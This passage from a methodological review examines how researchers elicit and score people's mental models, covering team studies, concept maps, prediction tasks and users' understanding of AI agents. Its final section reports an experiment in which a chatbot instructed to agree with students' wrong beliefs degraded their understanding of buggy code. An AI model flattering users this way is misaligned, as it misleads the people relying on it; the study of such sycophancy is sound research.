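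*Evaluating shared mental model measures*, published in *Behavior Research Methods*, tested three methods on 192 students, who played a flight-combat game in pairs. After a tutorial and some practice, each player did three tasks with the same eight concepts, such as "find the enemy" and "protect your teammate". The researchers then gave each pair a similarity score for each task.

| Task | What each player did | How the researchers scored similarity |
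|---|---|---|
| Concept mapping | Put the concepts in the order in which they come up during a mission | Number of links from one concept to the next that both players had, from 0 to 7 |
| Paired ratings | Rated how related each pair of concepts was, from 1 to 7 | Correlation between the two players' ratings |
| Causal mapping | Rated how much one concept decreases or increases another, from −3 to +3 | Distance ratio, from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible) |

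If all three tasks measured the same similarity, pairs of people who scored as similar on one should have scored as similar on the others. The strongest correlation was −0.26, between paired ratings and causal mapping. It is negative only because a low distance means high similarity. With complete data from 78 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for its size runs from about 0.04 to 0.46. Concept mapping did not correlate significantly with either of the other tasks.

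The researchers also matched every player with each of the 190 players who had not been their partner, creating 18,240 artificial pairs. If the methods measure the same thing, they should give consistent similarity scores for any two people, whether or not the two have played together. The correlations were even lower for these pairs, at −0.16 between paired ratings and causal mapping and 0.05 between concept mapping and paired ratings. Both were statistically significant, but each player appeared in 190 pairs, so the sample was far less informative than 18,240 independent pairs would have been.

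The researchers also swapped the scoring formulas, calculating distance ratios for the paired ratings and correlations for the causal maps. Scores from the same ratings but different formulas agreed much better than scores from different ratings but the same formula. So in this experiment, what people had to judge mattered more than how the researchers calculated similarity. The two causal maps that Schaffernicht and Groesser compared show that the calculation can matter a great deal elsewhere.

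Everyone did concept mapping first and causal mapping last. The paper argues that this fixed order may have inflated the correlations, but acknowledges that people may have been tired by the time they reached the causal map. Tiredness would have lowered the correlations by making people answer less carefully. The concept-mapping task was also unusually narrow. Players could only put the concepts in a single sequence, even though a pilot may watch for enemies and protect a teammate at the same time. The task's poor agreement with the others is therefore weak evidence about concept maps in which people can draw and label any link they like.

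Earlier comparisons reviewed in the same paper also found little agreement between methods. In 1999, Dorsey and colleagues scored people's paired ratings and concept maps against experts' models. The scores correlated positively, but too weakly to suggest that the methods measured the same thing. In 2007, Banks and Millward found no significant correlation between paired ratings and the procedures that both teammates reported. Participants supplied their own concepts for the procedures, so the two measures differed in content as well as method.

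In *Mental Model Metrics and Team Adaptability*, Resick, Murase and colleagues used Campbell and Fiske's approach with 56 teams of four students. Each team ran a city in the computer game SimCity and had to rebuild it after an earthquake. During the rebuilding, everyone judged the same ten decisions in three ways. They rated how related each pair was, ranked the decisions by priority, and rated the importance of each one separately. The researchers turned the relatedness ratings into Pathfinder networks. For each method, they calculated how similar the teammates' answers were and how closely they matched those of three people who knew the game well.

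| Methods compared | Correlation for similarity between teammates | Correlation for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Networks and priority rankings | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| Networks and importance ratings | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Priority rankings and importance ratings | 0.02 | 0.37 |

No two methods agreed well on both which teams had similar models and which had accurate ones. Networks and priority rankings agreed moderately about similarity but not at all about accuracy, while priority rankings and importance ratings agreed moderately about accuracy but not at all about similarity. Chance could explain some of this difference because the sample was small. With 42 teams, roughly the number in several of the analyses, the 95% confidence interval is 0.13 to 0.64 for a correlation of 0.42, and −0.29 to 0.32 for a correlation of 0.02.

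When the same method measured both, similarity and accuracy correlated at 0.37 for networks, 0.63 for rankings and 0.62 for importance ratings. Resick and colleagues see the two higher correlations as a sign that rankings and ratings don't distinguish well between similarity and accuracy. But some correlation would occur even with a flawless method, because if all four teammates gave exactly the experts' answers, they would also agree perfectly with one another.

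### What a team score says about one person

Evans and colleagues compared a person's map with that person's ratings and card sort. The team studies compared scores that each describe two or more people. Methods can show one of these kinds of agreement without the other.

Suppose Dana and Omar both rate "forbidden words" and "junk folder" as highly related, but both put the two cards in separate piles. Because their answers match on each task, both methods indicate that Dana and Omar think alike. The team score doesn't show that, for each person, the ratings link the two concepts while the card sort separates them.

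Conversely, two methods can each give a fairly good picture of each person and still produce similarity scores that hardly correlate. If everyone has just had the same training, all the pairs may be about equally similar, and most of the small differences between their scores will be measurement error. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* considers this unlikely in its own data, because the scores varied enough. It also rules out that players had failed to understand the game, since only 12 of the 88 pairs with results crashed their planes.

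The team studies therefore can't confirm the low agreement that Evans and colleagues found within individuals. They do show that team researchers can't treat these methods as interchangeable, because the choice affects both the similarity scores and how those scores relate to performance. In Resick and colleagues' experiment, only the networks helped predict how well teams adapted and performed. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus likewise found that the type of measure affects how strongly similarity relates to teamwork and performance, according to UC San Diego's *shared mental model*, an annotated guide to this research.

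### Water management in South Africa and France

*Waypoints on a Journey of Discovery* (Lynam, Mathevet and colleagues, 2012) compared two techniques for studying how people think about water and land. In ARDI (actors, resources, dynamics and interactions), people build a diagram of who is involved in managing a place, what resources it has, what processes change it, and how these affect one another. In consensus analysis, researchers measure how far people share the same beliefs. For part of the consensus analysis, people answered yes or no to lists of stakeholders and possible causes of problems, and sorted concepts into piles.

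In the Crocodile River catchment in South Africa, researchers used both techniques but appear to have chosen different respondents for each. They interviewed the ARDI respondents in one of two meeting rooms, and the others at home, at work or in national park offices. Any difference in the results could therefore come from the technique, the people or the place. In the Camargue, the delta of the Rhône in France, researchers collected ARDI diagrams and then applied consensus analysis to them. That combination can show whether people agree with one another, but not whether two elicitation methods give the same result for the same person.

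Lynam and colleagues contribute more to the theory of why methods might disagree. They propose that people put a mental model together when they need it, from what they already know and from cues in the situation, rather than carrying a finished one around. Some of that knowledge is quick associations built up by experience, and some is rules that people have to work through deliberately. They think the yes-or-no questions and card sorts mostly drew on associations, while ARDI made people reason.

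They expected people to agree more about things they had experienced directly than about complex processes. In the Camargue, most respondents agreed about who the main stakeholders were, but not about how people, resources and processes interacted. Long-standing members of the local water board also agreed with one another more than newcomers and outsiders did. These results fit the theory, but they can be explained without the distinction between associations and rules. People could agree more about stakeholders simply because it is easier to name them than to explain how a river delta works.

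The theory can also fit almost any result. Lynam and colleagues suggest that the South African respondents relied on associations because each met the researchers only once and had little reason to think hard, but that several of them relied on rules because they hoped to use the research for political ends. The researchers didn't measure motivation or control the settings, and they call their analysis subjective and qualitative.

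### Unreliable measures

People might have one stable model that each method records with a lot of random error. If so, a person who repeated a card sort would make noticeably different piles, and two methods would agree much better once researchers corrected for the reliability ceiling described earlier. Longer tasks or repeated sessions would help, because random errors average out.

Random error probably lowers the correlations in all these studies, but it can't easily explain the result of the driving experiment. Suppose that different people's ratings correlate at 0.40 on average, and that their card sorts do too. Random errors can only weaken the correlation between two people's answers, so each method must have a reliability of at least 0.40. If both methods measured the same model, one person's ratings and card sort should then correlate at √(0.40 × 0.40) = 0.40 or higher. Evans and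 colleagues found lower agreement between methods than between people, so something other than random error must have reduced the agreement between methods.

This reasoning depends on the methods being about equally reliable. If one of the three was much less reliable than the others, it would have distorted two of the three comparisons between methods but only one of the three averages between people. Retesting people on each task would show how reliable each method was.

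Unreliability better explains one of Resick and colleagues' results. Ranking decisions by priority and rating their importance are similar judgements, so it is hard to see what separate kinds of knowledge they could have measured. Yet the two methods barely agreed on which teams were similar. People could rate several decisions as equally important but had to put them in order when ranking them, so part of each ranking may have been arbitrary.

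### Methods that tap different knowledge

Under Cooke and colleagues' differential access hypothesis, by contrast, people who repeat a task should give much the same answers, and methods that elicit the same kind of judgement should agree with each other more than with methods that elicit something else. Correcting for unreliability shouldn't remove the disagreement.

Two methods can give weakly correlated results even when a person has not contradicted herself. Suppose Dana sorts 20 terms about her spam filter into five piles of four, so that 30 of the 190 possible pairs share a pile. She also draws a concept map with 25 links. If 15 of those links join terms from the same pile, the correlation between the map and the sort is 0.47. But she might sort the terms by kind, with parts of a message in one pile and buttons in another, and use the map to show causes. Causes often connect different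 kinds of things, such as a word in a message and the folder where the filter puts that message. If only 5 of the 25 links join terms from the same pile, the correlation drops to 0.04.

The flight-game experiment supports this explanation, because the kind of judgement players had to make affected agreement more than the scoring formula did. The paper suggests that putting concepts in sequence may draw on knowledge of procedures, while rating their relatedness may draw on knowledge of facts. The agreement Fiore and colleagues found between measures of relatedness also fits this explanation.

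For the driving experiment, the hypothesis predicts that relatedness ratings and card sorts should agree with each other better than either agrees with the concept maps, because participants judge which terms belong together in both. An average across all three methods can't test this. If the prediction fails, it is harder to argue that each method gave an accurate view of a different part of the same person's knowledge. Researchers need to make such predictions before they see the results, because otherwise they can explain any disagreement by saying that the methods measured different parts of a person's knowledge.

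The method can also add something the person never knew. Hyunjung Kim (2007), in *In Search of a Mental-Model-Like Concept for Group Level Modeling*, argues that a map reflects the person's mental model, the methods of elicitation and representation, and the mental model of the researcher who builds it. In a card sort, the researcher's influence comes partly from choosing the cards. If Dana has never thought about the "sender's record", she still has to put that card somewhere.

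### Models assembled in answer to the question

If people build their models on the spot, as Lynam et al. and Leiser believe, disagreement between methods should depend on what people have just seen, heard or done. Changing the order of the tasks should change the results, and later answers should show traces of earlier ones. People who repeat a task should give similar answers if the situation is the same, and their answers should change predictably if the cues change.

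| Test | If the measures are unreliable | If methods tap different knowledge | If people assemble models on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person repeats the task a week later | Answers vary at random | Answers stay much the same | Answers vary with the cues in the situation |
| The researcher corrects for unreliability | Methods agree well | Methods that ask for different judgements still disagree | Methods still disagree if they provide different cues |
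| The researcher changes the order of the tasks | No consistent change | Little change | Later answers reflect earlier tasks |
| The researcher averages several sessions | Agreement rises steadily | Disagreement between kinds of judgement remains | Only beliefs that recur in every session stand out |

The order effects in the driving experiment are the best evidence for this explanation from the studies that compared methods, because neither random error nor differential access predicts them. But they don't prove that people invented their models during the session. A card sort could remind someone of a belief they had held for years, as the physics problems may have done for Johnson's weaker students. People could also have become tired or bored by the time they reached the third task.

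To tell whether people were remembering a belief or inventing one, researchers would need to know what those people believed beforehand, which is also a problem for guided reflection. They could at least vary the cues deliberately. Before drawing the concept map, half the participants could read about a message that the filter marked as junk because of its links, and the other half about one it marked as junk because of its sender. If the two groups drew different maps from the same terms, and the difference disappeared a week later, the maps would have depended heavily on the situation. If each person's map kept the same main connections whatever they had read, those connections would be better candidates for a lasting mental model.

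More than one of these explanations can be true, and it probably takes at least two to explain the results of the driving experiment. Random error alone doesn't explain why the methods agreed less than the people did, and differential access alone doesn't explain the effects of order. Dana may have a few stable beliefs about forbidden words and her address book, report different parts of them in a map and a card sort, and improvise the rest of her answers.

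## Studies that check elicited models against performance

If Dana's interview and card sort give different pictures of her mental model, a researcher can judge which is better by comparing each with how well she manages her email, but not by comparing them only with each other. The reasoning behind such tests, given in *Evaluating user and system models* (Kellogg and Breen, 1987), is that a user's mental model should affect their performance and help explain their errors. Experienced users' models should therefore match the system more closely than beginners' do.

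Suppose 50 users each give an interview and do a card sort, and the researcher scores both for accuracy. Each user then has to find out why a bank's emails keep landing in a mailbox's junk folder and fix the problem. If interview scores correlate with success at 0.40 and card-sort scores at 0.05, the interview scores probably reflect knowledge that helps people make repairs. The card-sort scores may reflect some other knowledge, or mostly noise. Psychologists call an outside measure such as repair success a criterion.

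### How performance and understanding can come apart

People can perform well without understanding much. Dana's morning check of her junk folder would save messages even if she had no idea how the filter worked. The people who ran Berry and Broadbent's sugar factory best also tended to answer fewer questions about it correctly. Gary and Wood suggest in *Mental Models, Decision Making and Performance in Complex Tasks* that people turn their responses to familiar situations into rules of thumb, which can develop through repetition alone, without any knowledge of cause and effect. Once people apply these rules automatically, they may no longer be able to recall them.

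Someone can also perform badly despite having a good model. An engineer who helped write a spam filter could miss a job offer because she never checks her junk folder. Other people may have a good model but struggle to put it into words. Jonassen and Cho, in *Externalizing Mental Models with Mindtools*, cite a 1982 study in which air traffic controllers found it hard to describe their mental image of the system's state.

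Even a clear correlation between the accuracy of people's elicited models and their performance may have another cause, such as general ability. If general ability correlates at 0.50 with each, accuracy and performance would correlate at 0.25 even if nobody used their model.

The performance measure also has to be separate from the task used to elicit the model. In 1980, McCloskey, Caramazza and Green asked students to draw the path of a metal ball after it leaves a curved tube. The students drew curved paths 36% of the time, although the ball would travel in a straight line, and the researchers inferred that these students had a different mental model of motion. The inference is reasonable, but researchers could not then use the same drawings to show that the model predicts performance. Gary and Wood similarly criticize earlier researchers who studied complex decisions and blamed poor performance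 on poor mental models without testing the connection.

### Four measures of knowledge about aircraft electronics

*Measuring mental models* (Rowe and Cooke, 1995) compared four measures by how well they predicted troubleshooting performance. The comparison was meant to help trainers choose a measure, since researchers had not agreed on one. The study was part of a research programme on finding faults in aircraft electronics. *An Evaluative Comparison of Techniques for Measuring Student System Knowledge* (Cook, Rowe and colleagues, 1995) describes the programme's practical aim, a computer tutor that infers what students know from their actions and decides what help to give them. Such a tutor needs to measure the knowledge that affects repairs.

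The four measures were relatedness ratings, diagrams, think-alouds and laddering interviews. In a laddering interview, the researcher starts from one concept and keeps asking what it consists of or what it is for. If Dana said that the filter checks the sender and the words, the researcher would ask what it checks about the sender, then what it does with the result, and so on until Dana had nothing to add.

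Laddering interviews, relatedness ratings and diagrams predicted troubleshooting performance, but think-alouds correlated with it only weakly. Two of the first three measures predicted performance independently of each other.

The laddering result is encouraging for self-report, because the interview relies entirely on what people say. It also fits Hoffman and colleagues' view that people report their understanding better with some guidance, since think-alouds give little guidance. But the two methods also differ in scope, because a laddering interview can cover the whole system, while a think-aloud covers only what someone thinks about during a particular task.

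Because practice makes think-alouds less complete, a researcher who counts correct statements could also score a beginner above an expert. Think-alouds can therefore be a poor way to rank people by skill, but Jonassen and Cho still recommend them for finding out which concepts people use while solving a problem, and in what order.

Jonassen and Cho also describe a 1999 study by Jonassen and Henning in which better troubleshooters had better Pathfinder networks, images of the system and metaphors for it. Performance was also related to debriefings after the task, which resemble guided task reflection. The measures were "highly related", apparently to one another as well as to performance, which would make this a clearer case of convergence than the driving experiment. But Jonassen and Cho give no correlations, and strong students may do well on every measure.

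Studies of physics problem solving give card sorting some support. In a 1981 study by Chi and colleagues, novices sorted problems by surface features, such as whether they involved an inclined plane, while experts sorted them by the physical principles needed to solve them. Hardiman and colleagues later found that novices who judged problems by their principles also solved them better than other novices. This comparison among novices is more informative than one between novices and experts, because experts and novices differ in many ways besides their mental models.

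### What independent prediction implies

A measure predicts performance independently if it improves the prediction after the researcher has taken the other measures into account. Whether it can do so depends partly on how closely the measures agree. If two measures each correlate with performance at *r*, and with each other at *a*, together they explain this share of the variation in performance:

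2*r*² / (1 + *a*)

Suppose that laddering interviews and relatedness ratings each correlate with performance at 0.50. Either one alone explains 25% of the variation.

| Correlation between the two measures | Variation they explain together |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.20 | 42% |
| 0.50 | 33% |
| 0.80 | 28% |
| 1 | 25% |

Researchers gain more from using both measures when the two agree less. Interviews might reveal the order in which signals pass through the equipment, while ratings reveal which parts tend to fail together. A technician could know a lot about one and little about the other, and both would help with repairs. As the differential access hypothesis also implies, the two measures could then show low agreement without either being wrong.

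Two measures of users' mental models can each predict performance independently even if they capture the same knowledge. Suppose that knowledge correlates with performance at 0.70 and each measure has a reliability of 0.50. Measurement error would lower each measure's correlation with performance to about 0.49, and the measures would correlate with each other at 0.50. One measure alone would explain just under 25% of the variation in performance, and both together would explain 33%. The second measure improves prediction in this case only because combining two noisy scores cancels out some of the noise. Correcting the correlation between the measures for unreliability would help to show whether they capture the same knowledge.

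A measure that predicts performance, but not independently of other measures, may still be good, because it may only overlap with them. When two measures overlap heavily, small chance differences can determine which one appears to improve the prediction.

### Diagrams that did not go with better predictions

Rowe and Cooke found that diagrams predicted troubleshooting performance, whereas in St-Cyr and Burns's experiment better diagrams did not go with better predictions.

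The two findings are compatible, because predicting a system's behaviour and repairing it can require different knowledge. Dana could draw the filter's parts correctly but be unable to work out whether a particular message would exceed the threshold. Omar could know none of the parts and still predict where most messages will go, because they resemble messages he has seen before. That functional model would help him less with a repair.

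When users' diagrams of a system disagree with their predictions of its behaviour, it is hard to say which method failed. A researcher could add a repair task that no participant has practised. If the diagrams predicted who succeeded at the repairs and the prediction scores did not, the diagrams would have captured useful structural knowledge.

### Causal beliefs in a business simulation

Gary and Wood measured people's mental models before the performance that the models were supposed to predict. In their experiment, 63 MBA students managed a product from launch to decline, aiming for the highest total profit over 40 simulated quarters. The students were randomly assigned to one of two versions. The simpler one had two decisions, price and production capacity, and 19 connected variables. The harder one added marketing, a competitor and more variables, bringing the total to over 30.

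The students played three rounds, with feedback on their results after every decision. They then filled in a questionnaire that presented pairs of variables from the simulation. For each pair, they said whether one affected the other and, if so, in which direction. Some pairs had no causal connection. The students then played three more rounds, and 43 of them played again 15 weeks later.

Students with more accurate mental models performed better. Students with greater ability had more accurate models, and the complexity of the simulation affected both accuracy and performance. Gary and Wood had planned to control for ability and motivation, which partly addresses the concern that a shared cause might explain the link between accuracy and performance.

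The questionnaire itself may have strengthened the relation. Students spent about 75 minutes on it and questions about their confidence, and it directed their attention to causal connections just before they played again. A student who had half noticed that price affects demand might have started to use that knowledge only after answering a question about it. A group that played on without answering any questions would have shown whether this happened.

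Gary and Wood conclude that better decision-making could raise performance in such settings by up to 100%. This experiment can't show how much of that gain would come from more accurate mental models, because it didn't assign students to have accurate or inaccurate ones. Testing this would require teaching some people the causal structure and comparing them with people taught something else. When Rismani and colleagues did something similar with a writing assistant, people's understanding improved, but they left more errors in their letters.

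### Correct links and matching structures in concept maps

Researchers can also test whether a method separates people who have learned about a system from people who haven't. Schmidt, Rix and colleagues did this in *Validity of Concept Mapping for Assessing Mental Models of System Functioning* (2024) with 58 apprentice vehicle mechanics at German vocational schools. The apprentices drew concept maps of a bike, a traffic system and fuel temperature control. Only the third-year apprentices had covered fuel temperature control in class.

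Everyone received a fixed set of concepts, ranging from the purpose of the system to the properties of its parts, and labelled the links between them in their own words. Schmidt and colleagues scored each map's content by dividing the number of correct statements about how the system works by the number of links in a reference map. They scored its structure by calculating how much its links overlapped with those in the reference map, as researchers do with Pathfinder networks.

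| Average score | Second-years | Third-years |
|---|---|---|
| Content, bike and traffic | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Content, fuel temperature control | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Structure, bike and traffic | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Structure, fuel temperature control | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The content score separated the third-year apprentices from the second-years on fuel temperature control, which only the third-years had studied. The second-years drew good maps of bikes and traffic, so they were probably not just worse at drawing maps. But the structure score for fuel temperature control was about as low for the third-years as for the second-years.

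One likely reason is that the structure score penalised correct answers. In the reference map of the bike, the chain helps transmit motion, which makes the wheel rotate. If an apprentice linked the chain directly to the wheel's rotation, the coders accepted the statement as correct, but the link lowered the overlap because it wasn't in the reference map.

The content result is weaker than it appears in the table. The second-years worked with an earlier version of the fuel materials, whose reference map had 31 links, compared with 27 in the later one. Dividing by 27 for both groups would raise the second-years' score from 0.36 to 0.42. The second-years made 11.3 correct statements on average, and the third-years made 15.4. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −0.5 to 8.7.

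If Schmidt and colleagues had calculated only the overlap, they might have concluded that concept maps can't detect knowledge of a complex system. When a method fails to predict a criterion, the material it produced may be good but poorly scored.

### Shared models, teamwork and team performance

Enough studies of teams have tested mental models against performance for their results to be combined. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) analysed 23 studies of 1,511 teams, with about 5,700 members, to see how the similarity of teammates' models related to performance and to team process. Team process is what members do to get the work done, such as planning, coordinating and backing each other up. The table gives average correlations corrected for unreliability, with the number of studies in brackets.

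| Measure of the models | Team process | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.22 (17) | 0.33 (19) |
| **How researchers elicited the models** | | |
| Relatedness ratings | 0.27 (6) | 0.23 (9) |
| Concept maps or card sorts | 0.17 (3) | 0.31 (6) |
| Questionnaires or rating scales | −0.05 (5) | 0.39 (6) |
| Content analysis of people's own accounts or maps | – | 0.56 (2) |
| **How researchers represented structure** | | |
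| Pathfinder network | 0.31 (3) | 0.31 (5) |
| Concept maps or card sorts | 0.17 (3) | 0.31 (6) |
| Not at all | 0.05 (9) | 0.32 (9) |

Teams whose members had more similar mental models tended to perform better, whichever method researchers used to elicit the models. Similarity was associated with better team process only when the method recorded how people connected the concepts. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus conclude that the content of people's knowledge predicts performance, while its structure predicts both performance and process.

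A questionnaire can miss differences that matter for coordination. Suppose Dana and Omar look after a shared mailbox and both rate the address book and the word list as very important. Their answers match, but Dana thinks the address book overrides the word list and Omar thinks the reverse, so they would look for a missing message from a friend in different folders.

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus use "structure" in a different sense from the apprentice experiment. They asked whether a method recorded connections at all, and concept maps do so under either of Schmidt and colleagues' scores. The apprentices' structure score measured how closely the connections in their maps matched those in one reference map.

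The differences between methods are much less certain than the averages suggest. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus treat relatedness ratings as a better predictor of process than concept maps and card sorts, because the two confidence intervals don't overlap. But their interval for the ratings runs from 0.27 to 0.27, which is too narrow for a sample of 271 teams. Before correction for unreliability, the correlations were 0.24 for the ratings (ordinary 95% interval about 0.12 to 0.35) and 0.16 for the maps and sorts (about 0.02 to 0.29). These intervals overlap so much that chance could easily explain the difference.

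Results also differed among the questionnaire studies. The average correlation with process was close to zero, but DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus estimate that the true correlation varies by setting, mostly between −0.52 and 0.43. Some questionnaires may have predicted process well and others badly. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus advise against fine comparisons between methods until there are more studies.

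Better teamwork seems to explain only a small part of the relation between similarity and performance. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus cite a correlation of 0.31 between team process and performance from another meta-analysis. If shared models helped performance only by improving process, which correlates with similarity at 0.22, then similarity and performance should correlate at about 0.07 (0.22 × 0.31), but the average they found was 0.33.

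Accuracy might explain some of the rest, since it was correlated with similarity in Resick and colleagues' SimCity experiment. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus excluded studies that measured only accuracy, so their results can't separate the benefit of having similar models from that of having accurate ones.

The studies also used different methods on different teams. If researchers tended to use Pathfinder with flight crews and questionnaires with managers, some of the apparent difference between methods would be due to the teams' jobs. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus suggest using several methods on the same teams, much as Rowe and Cooke did with individual troubleshooters.

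## Experiments and field studies with AI systems

Researchers who study users of AI systems mostly test whether an explanation, a description or some practice improves people's understanding. They rarely set out to test whether two methods agree, but several took more than one measure from the same users, so we can compare the results.

In 2007, Joe Tullio and colleagues conducted an early field study using only interviews. They followed office workers for six weeks as they used a system that estimated how interruptible their managers were. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, report that explanations helped the workers drop some misconceptions but didn't change the overall structure of their mental models. Dana's mental model might change in a similar way. If someone told her that the filter checks links, she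 could add links to her list of forbidden things and still believe that the filter works from a list.

We can't tell from the interviews alone how much of this stability came from the workers' beliefs, because people who answer similar questions several times may repeat what they said before. A prediction task alongside the interviews would have helped to separate stable beliefs from repeated answers.

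### Describing an agent and predicting its moves

Anderson and colleagues used both kinds of measure with 124 students who had never studied AI, in the 14-decision experiment that Dodge and Burnett later discussed. The students watched a program play a simple strategy game. The program, a reinforcement-learning agent, had learned by trial and error to estimate how many points each action would bring. It controlled a tank and chose which of four objects to attack. Before each decision, the students predicted its choice and gave a reason. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions.

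One group saw only the agent's moves and the score. Another also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affected the agent's estimates. A third saw reward bars, which break down the points the agent expected by type, such as points for damaging enemies. The last group saw both maps and bars.

Anderson and colleagues scored the descriptions by giving 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent behaves consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies instead of friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added or deducted a few points for subtler insights and mistakes. Students who saw both explanations scored about 23 points higher than those who saw neither. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published analysis of variance, is roughly 7 to 38.

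However, at three of the 14 decisions, the students who had seen both explanations made the least accurate predictions of the four groups, and those who had seen neither made the most accurate.

The reasons students gave for their predictions at one of these three decisions help explain the disagreement. A student who had seen no explanations correctly predicted which enemy the agent would attack, reasoning that it had the lowest health. Another, who had seen both explanations, reasoned that the agent attacks enemies with more health, and predicted wrongly. Yet students' descriptions earned credit for saying that the agent generally prefers healthy targets. This decision seems to have been an exception, so a belief that would have raised a student's description score led to a wrong prediction.

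Time pressure may also have contributed. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), an earlier report on the same experiment, reports 27 occasions when a student ran out of time, 17 of them in the group with both explanations. Students in that group had far more to look at, and some complained that they couldn't tell which information mattered. They may have understood the agent reasonably well but lacked the time to predict its next action.

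The measures agreed better about the reward bars. In their descriptions, 46 students said that the agent tries to maximise its score, and 36 of them had seen the bars. Students who had seen the bars also predicted the agent's actions better at all three decisions that involved an enemy tank. The agent ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack, although most people expected it to defend its friends from them. The bars showed how few points it expected from attacking a tank instead of another enemy.

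In the groups that didn't see reward bars, engineering students and experienced gamers tended to write better descriptions. Background had little or no relation to how accurately students predicted what the system would do. Perhaps people with technical training are better at describing a system in the terms researchers look for, whether or not they can anticipate its behavior.

All these comparisons are between groups. To test whether the two methods converge in the sense used here, a researcher would need to correlate each student's description score with their prediction accuracy.

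### Near misses in a prediction task

Anderson and colleagues gave one point for a correct prediction and none for an incorrect one. This is the usual scoring method for prediction tasks, but it treats all wrong answers alike. Researchers also learn little from it when a decision is so easy to predict that everyone gets it right, or so hard that nobody does. For example, almost every prediction would be wrong in a game with hundreds of possible moves.

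In 2025, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in *Loss in Value*, tried a graded score that Koujalgi and colleagues had proposed the year before. Their 69 users watched an agent play an expanded form of tic-tac-toe and predicted 17 of its moves. For each possible move, the agent estimated its chances of winning and losing. Subtracting the second from the first gives the value of the move, and the user's error is the difference between two values:

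prediction error = | value of the agent's move − value of the predicted move |

Suppose the agent picks a move with an estimated 60% chance of winning and 30% chance of losing, which gives it a value of 30 (60 − 30). Omar predicts a move with chances of 57% and 31%, which has a value of 26, so his error is 4. Priya predicts a move with chances of 20% and 65%, which has a value of −45, so her error is 75. Right-or-wrong scoring would give both of them zero. If the agent rated two moves equally good and chose one at random, a user who predicted the other would have no error.

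Hamid and colleagues used this score to compare two versions of the agent's explanations. Of the 69 users, 34 saw the original version and 35 saw one that designers had revised to suit a wider range of problem-solving styles. They also used a questionnaire to divide the users by style. "Abi-like" users had at least three of five characteristics, which included caution about technology and less confidence with it than their peers. The others were "Tim-like". The table gives the number of moves at which the two versions produced visibly different results.

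| Users and moves compared | Graded score | Right-or-wrong score |
|---|---|---|
| All users, all 17 moves | 6 | 1 |
| Abi-like users, the six moves above | 6 | 3 |
| Tim-like users, the six moves above | 4 | 2 |

Right-or-wrong scoring had hidden a problem with the revised version. It listed the five moves that the agent had rated highest on its previous turn, and over a third of the people who saw this list said it was useful. At three of the six moves, the game had not changed course since that turn, so predicting a move from the list usually worked well. At the other three, the opponent's latest move had changed the game and made the list obsolete, but users of the revised version still tended to pick a move from it.

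The effect of the revised explanations varied by users' style and by move. At one move, they made everyone's predictions worse, especially those of Tim-like users. At another, Tim-like users did well with either version, while Abi-like users did worse with the revised one. An average over all users and moves would have combined these effects.

The table probably exaggerates the advantage of graded scoring, though. Hamid and colleagues looked for differences by eye in box plots, which show the median and the middle half of each group's scores. When every score is 0 or 1, two groups' plots would look identical even if 55% of one group and 70% of the other got a move wrong. Comparing the percentages might have revealed more differences. The researchers also selected the six moves because the graded scores differed there, so graded scores were likely to pick up more differences between styles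 at those moves.

A small error doesn't always mean that the user understands the agent. When the agent is about to lose no matter what it does, all its moves have nearly the same value, so a random guess scores almost as well as an informed one. To account for this, researchers could compare each user's error with the average error from random guessing.

Hamid and colleagues also had the same users explain in writing how the agent worked, so that the explanations and the predictions could be checked against each other. But *Loss in Value* compares two ways of scoring the predictions, so its results don't show whether users who explained the agent well also predicted it well.

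### Quizzes, ratings and performance

Researchers often use prediction tasks as a substitute for something harder to study, such as whether people make better decisions with an AI system's help. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested two such substitutes, a proxy task in which people predicted the AI's decisions and ratings of how much people trusted and liked the system. Neither predicted how well people did when they made real decisions with the system's help.

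A likely reason is that people who have to predict an AI's decision study the AI, while people who have to make the decision themselves think mostly about the problem and may only glance at the AI's explanation. A user could therefore predict the AI's decisions well and still fail to use that knowledge at work.

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between ratings and results. They studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users even when the users are wrong. In their experiment, 24 undergraduates tried to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, with a different chatbot for each. Only one chatbot had instructions to support the student's beliefs. Each program contained four planted errors, and students had 10 to 15 minutes to improve it.

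Before and after using each chatbot, the students took a quiz with 12 statements about the program. They rated each statement from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Bo and colleagues reversed the ratings of the false statements, so that a positive number always meant a correct belief. They calculated the average rating and the number of correct beliefs.

Suppose a student starts with seven correct beliefs, each rated 20, and five wrong ones, each rated −20. The average is (7 × 20 − 5 × 20) / 12, or 3.3. After talking to the chatbot, the student is more confident in the correct beliefs (60 each) and less confident in the wrong ones (−5 each). The average rises to 32.9, but the student still has only seven correct beliefs.

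The two scores led to different conclusions about sycophancy. After adjusting for the students' earlier answers and some other differences, Bo and colleagues estimated that the sycophantic chatbot lowered the average rating by about 22 points. It had no clear effect on the number of correct beliefs, though with only 24 students, a modest effect would have been easy to miss. So whether the chatbot harmed students' mental models depends on whether a mental model includes a person's confidence.

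The 22-point estimate probably doesn't apply to everyone. Bo and colleagues found a smaller effect among students who used chatbots more often, and their figures appear to imply a drop of only about 4 points for this group.

The quiz measured students' models of the task, not of the chatbot. One of its 12 statements was that the code for loading the data contained a mistake. Eight of the statements were true for one program and false for the other, so a student who gave the same answers both times would have got many wrong. This made the quiz a good test of whether students understood each program, but a student could get every answer right without noticing that the chatbot agreed with everything they said.

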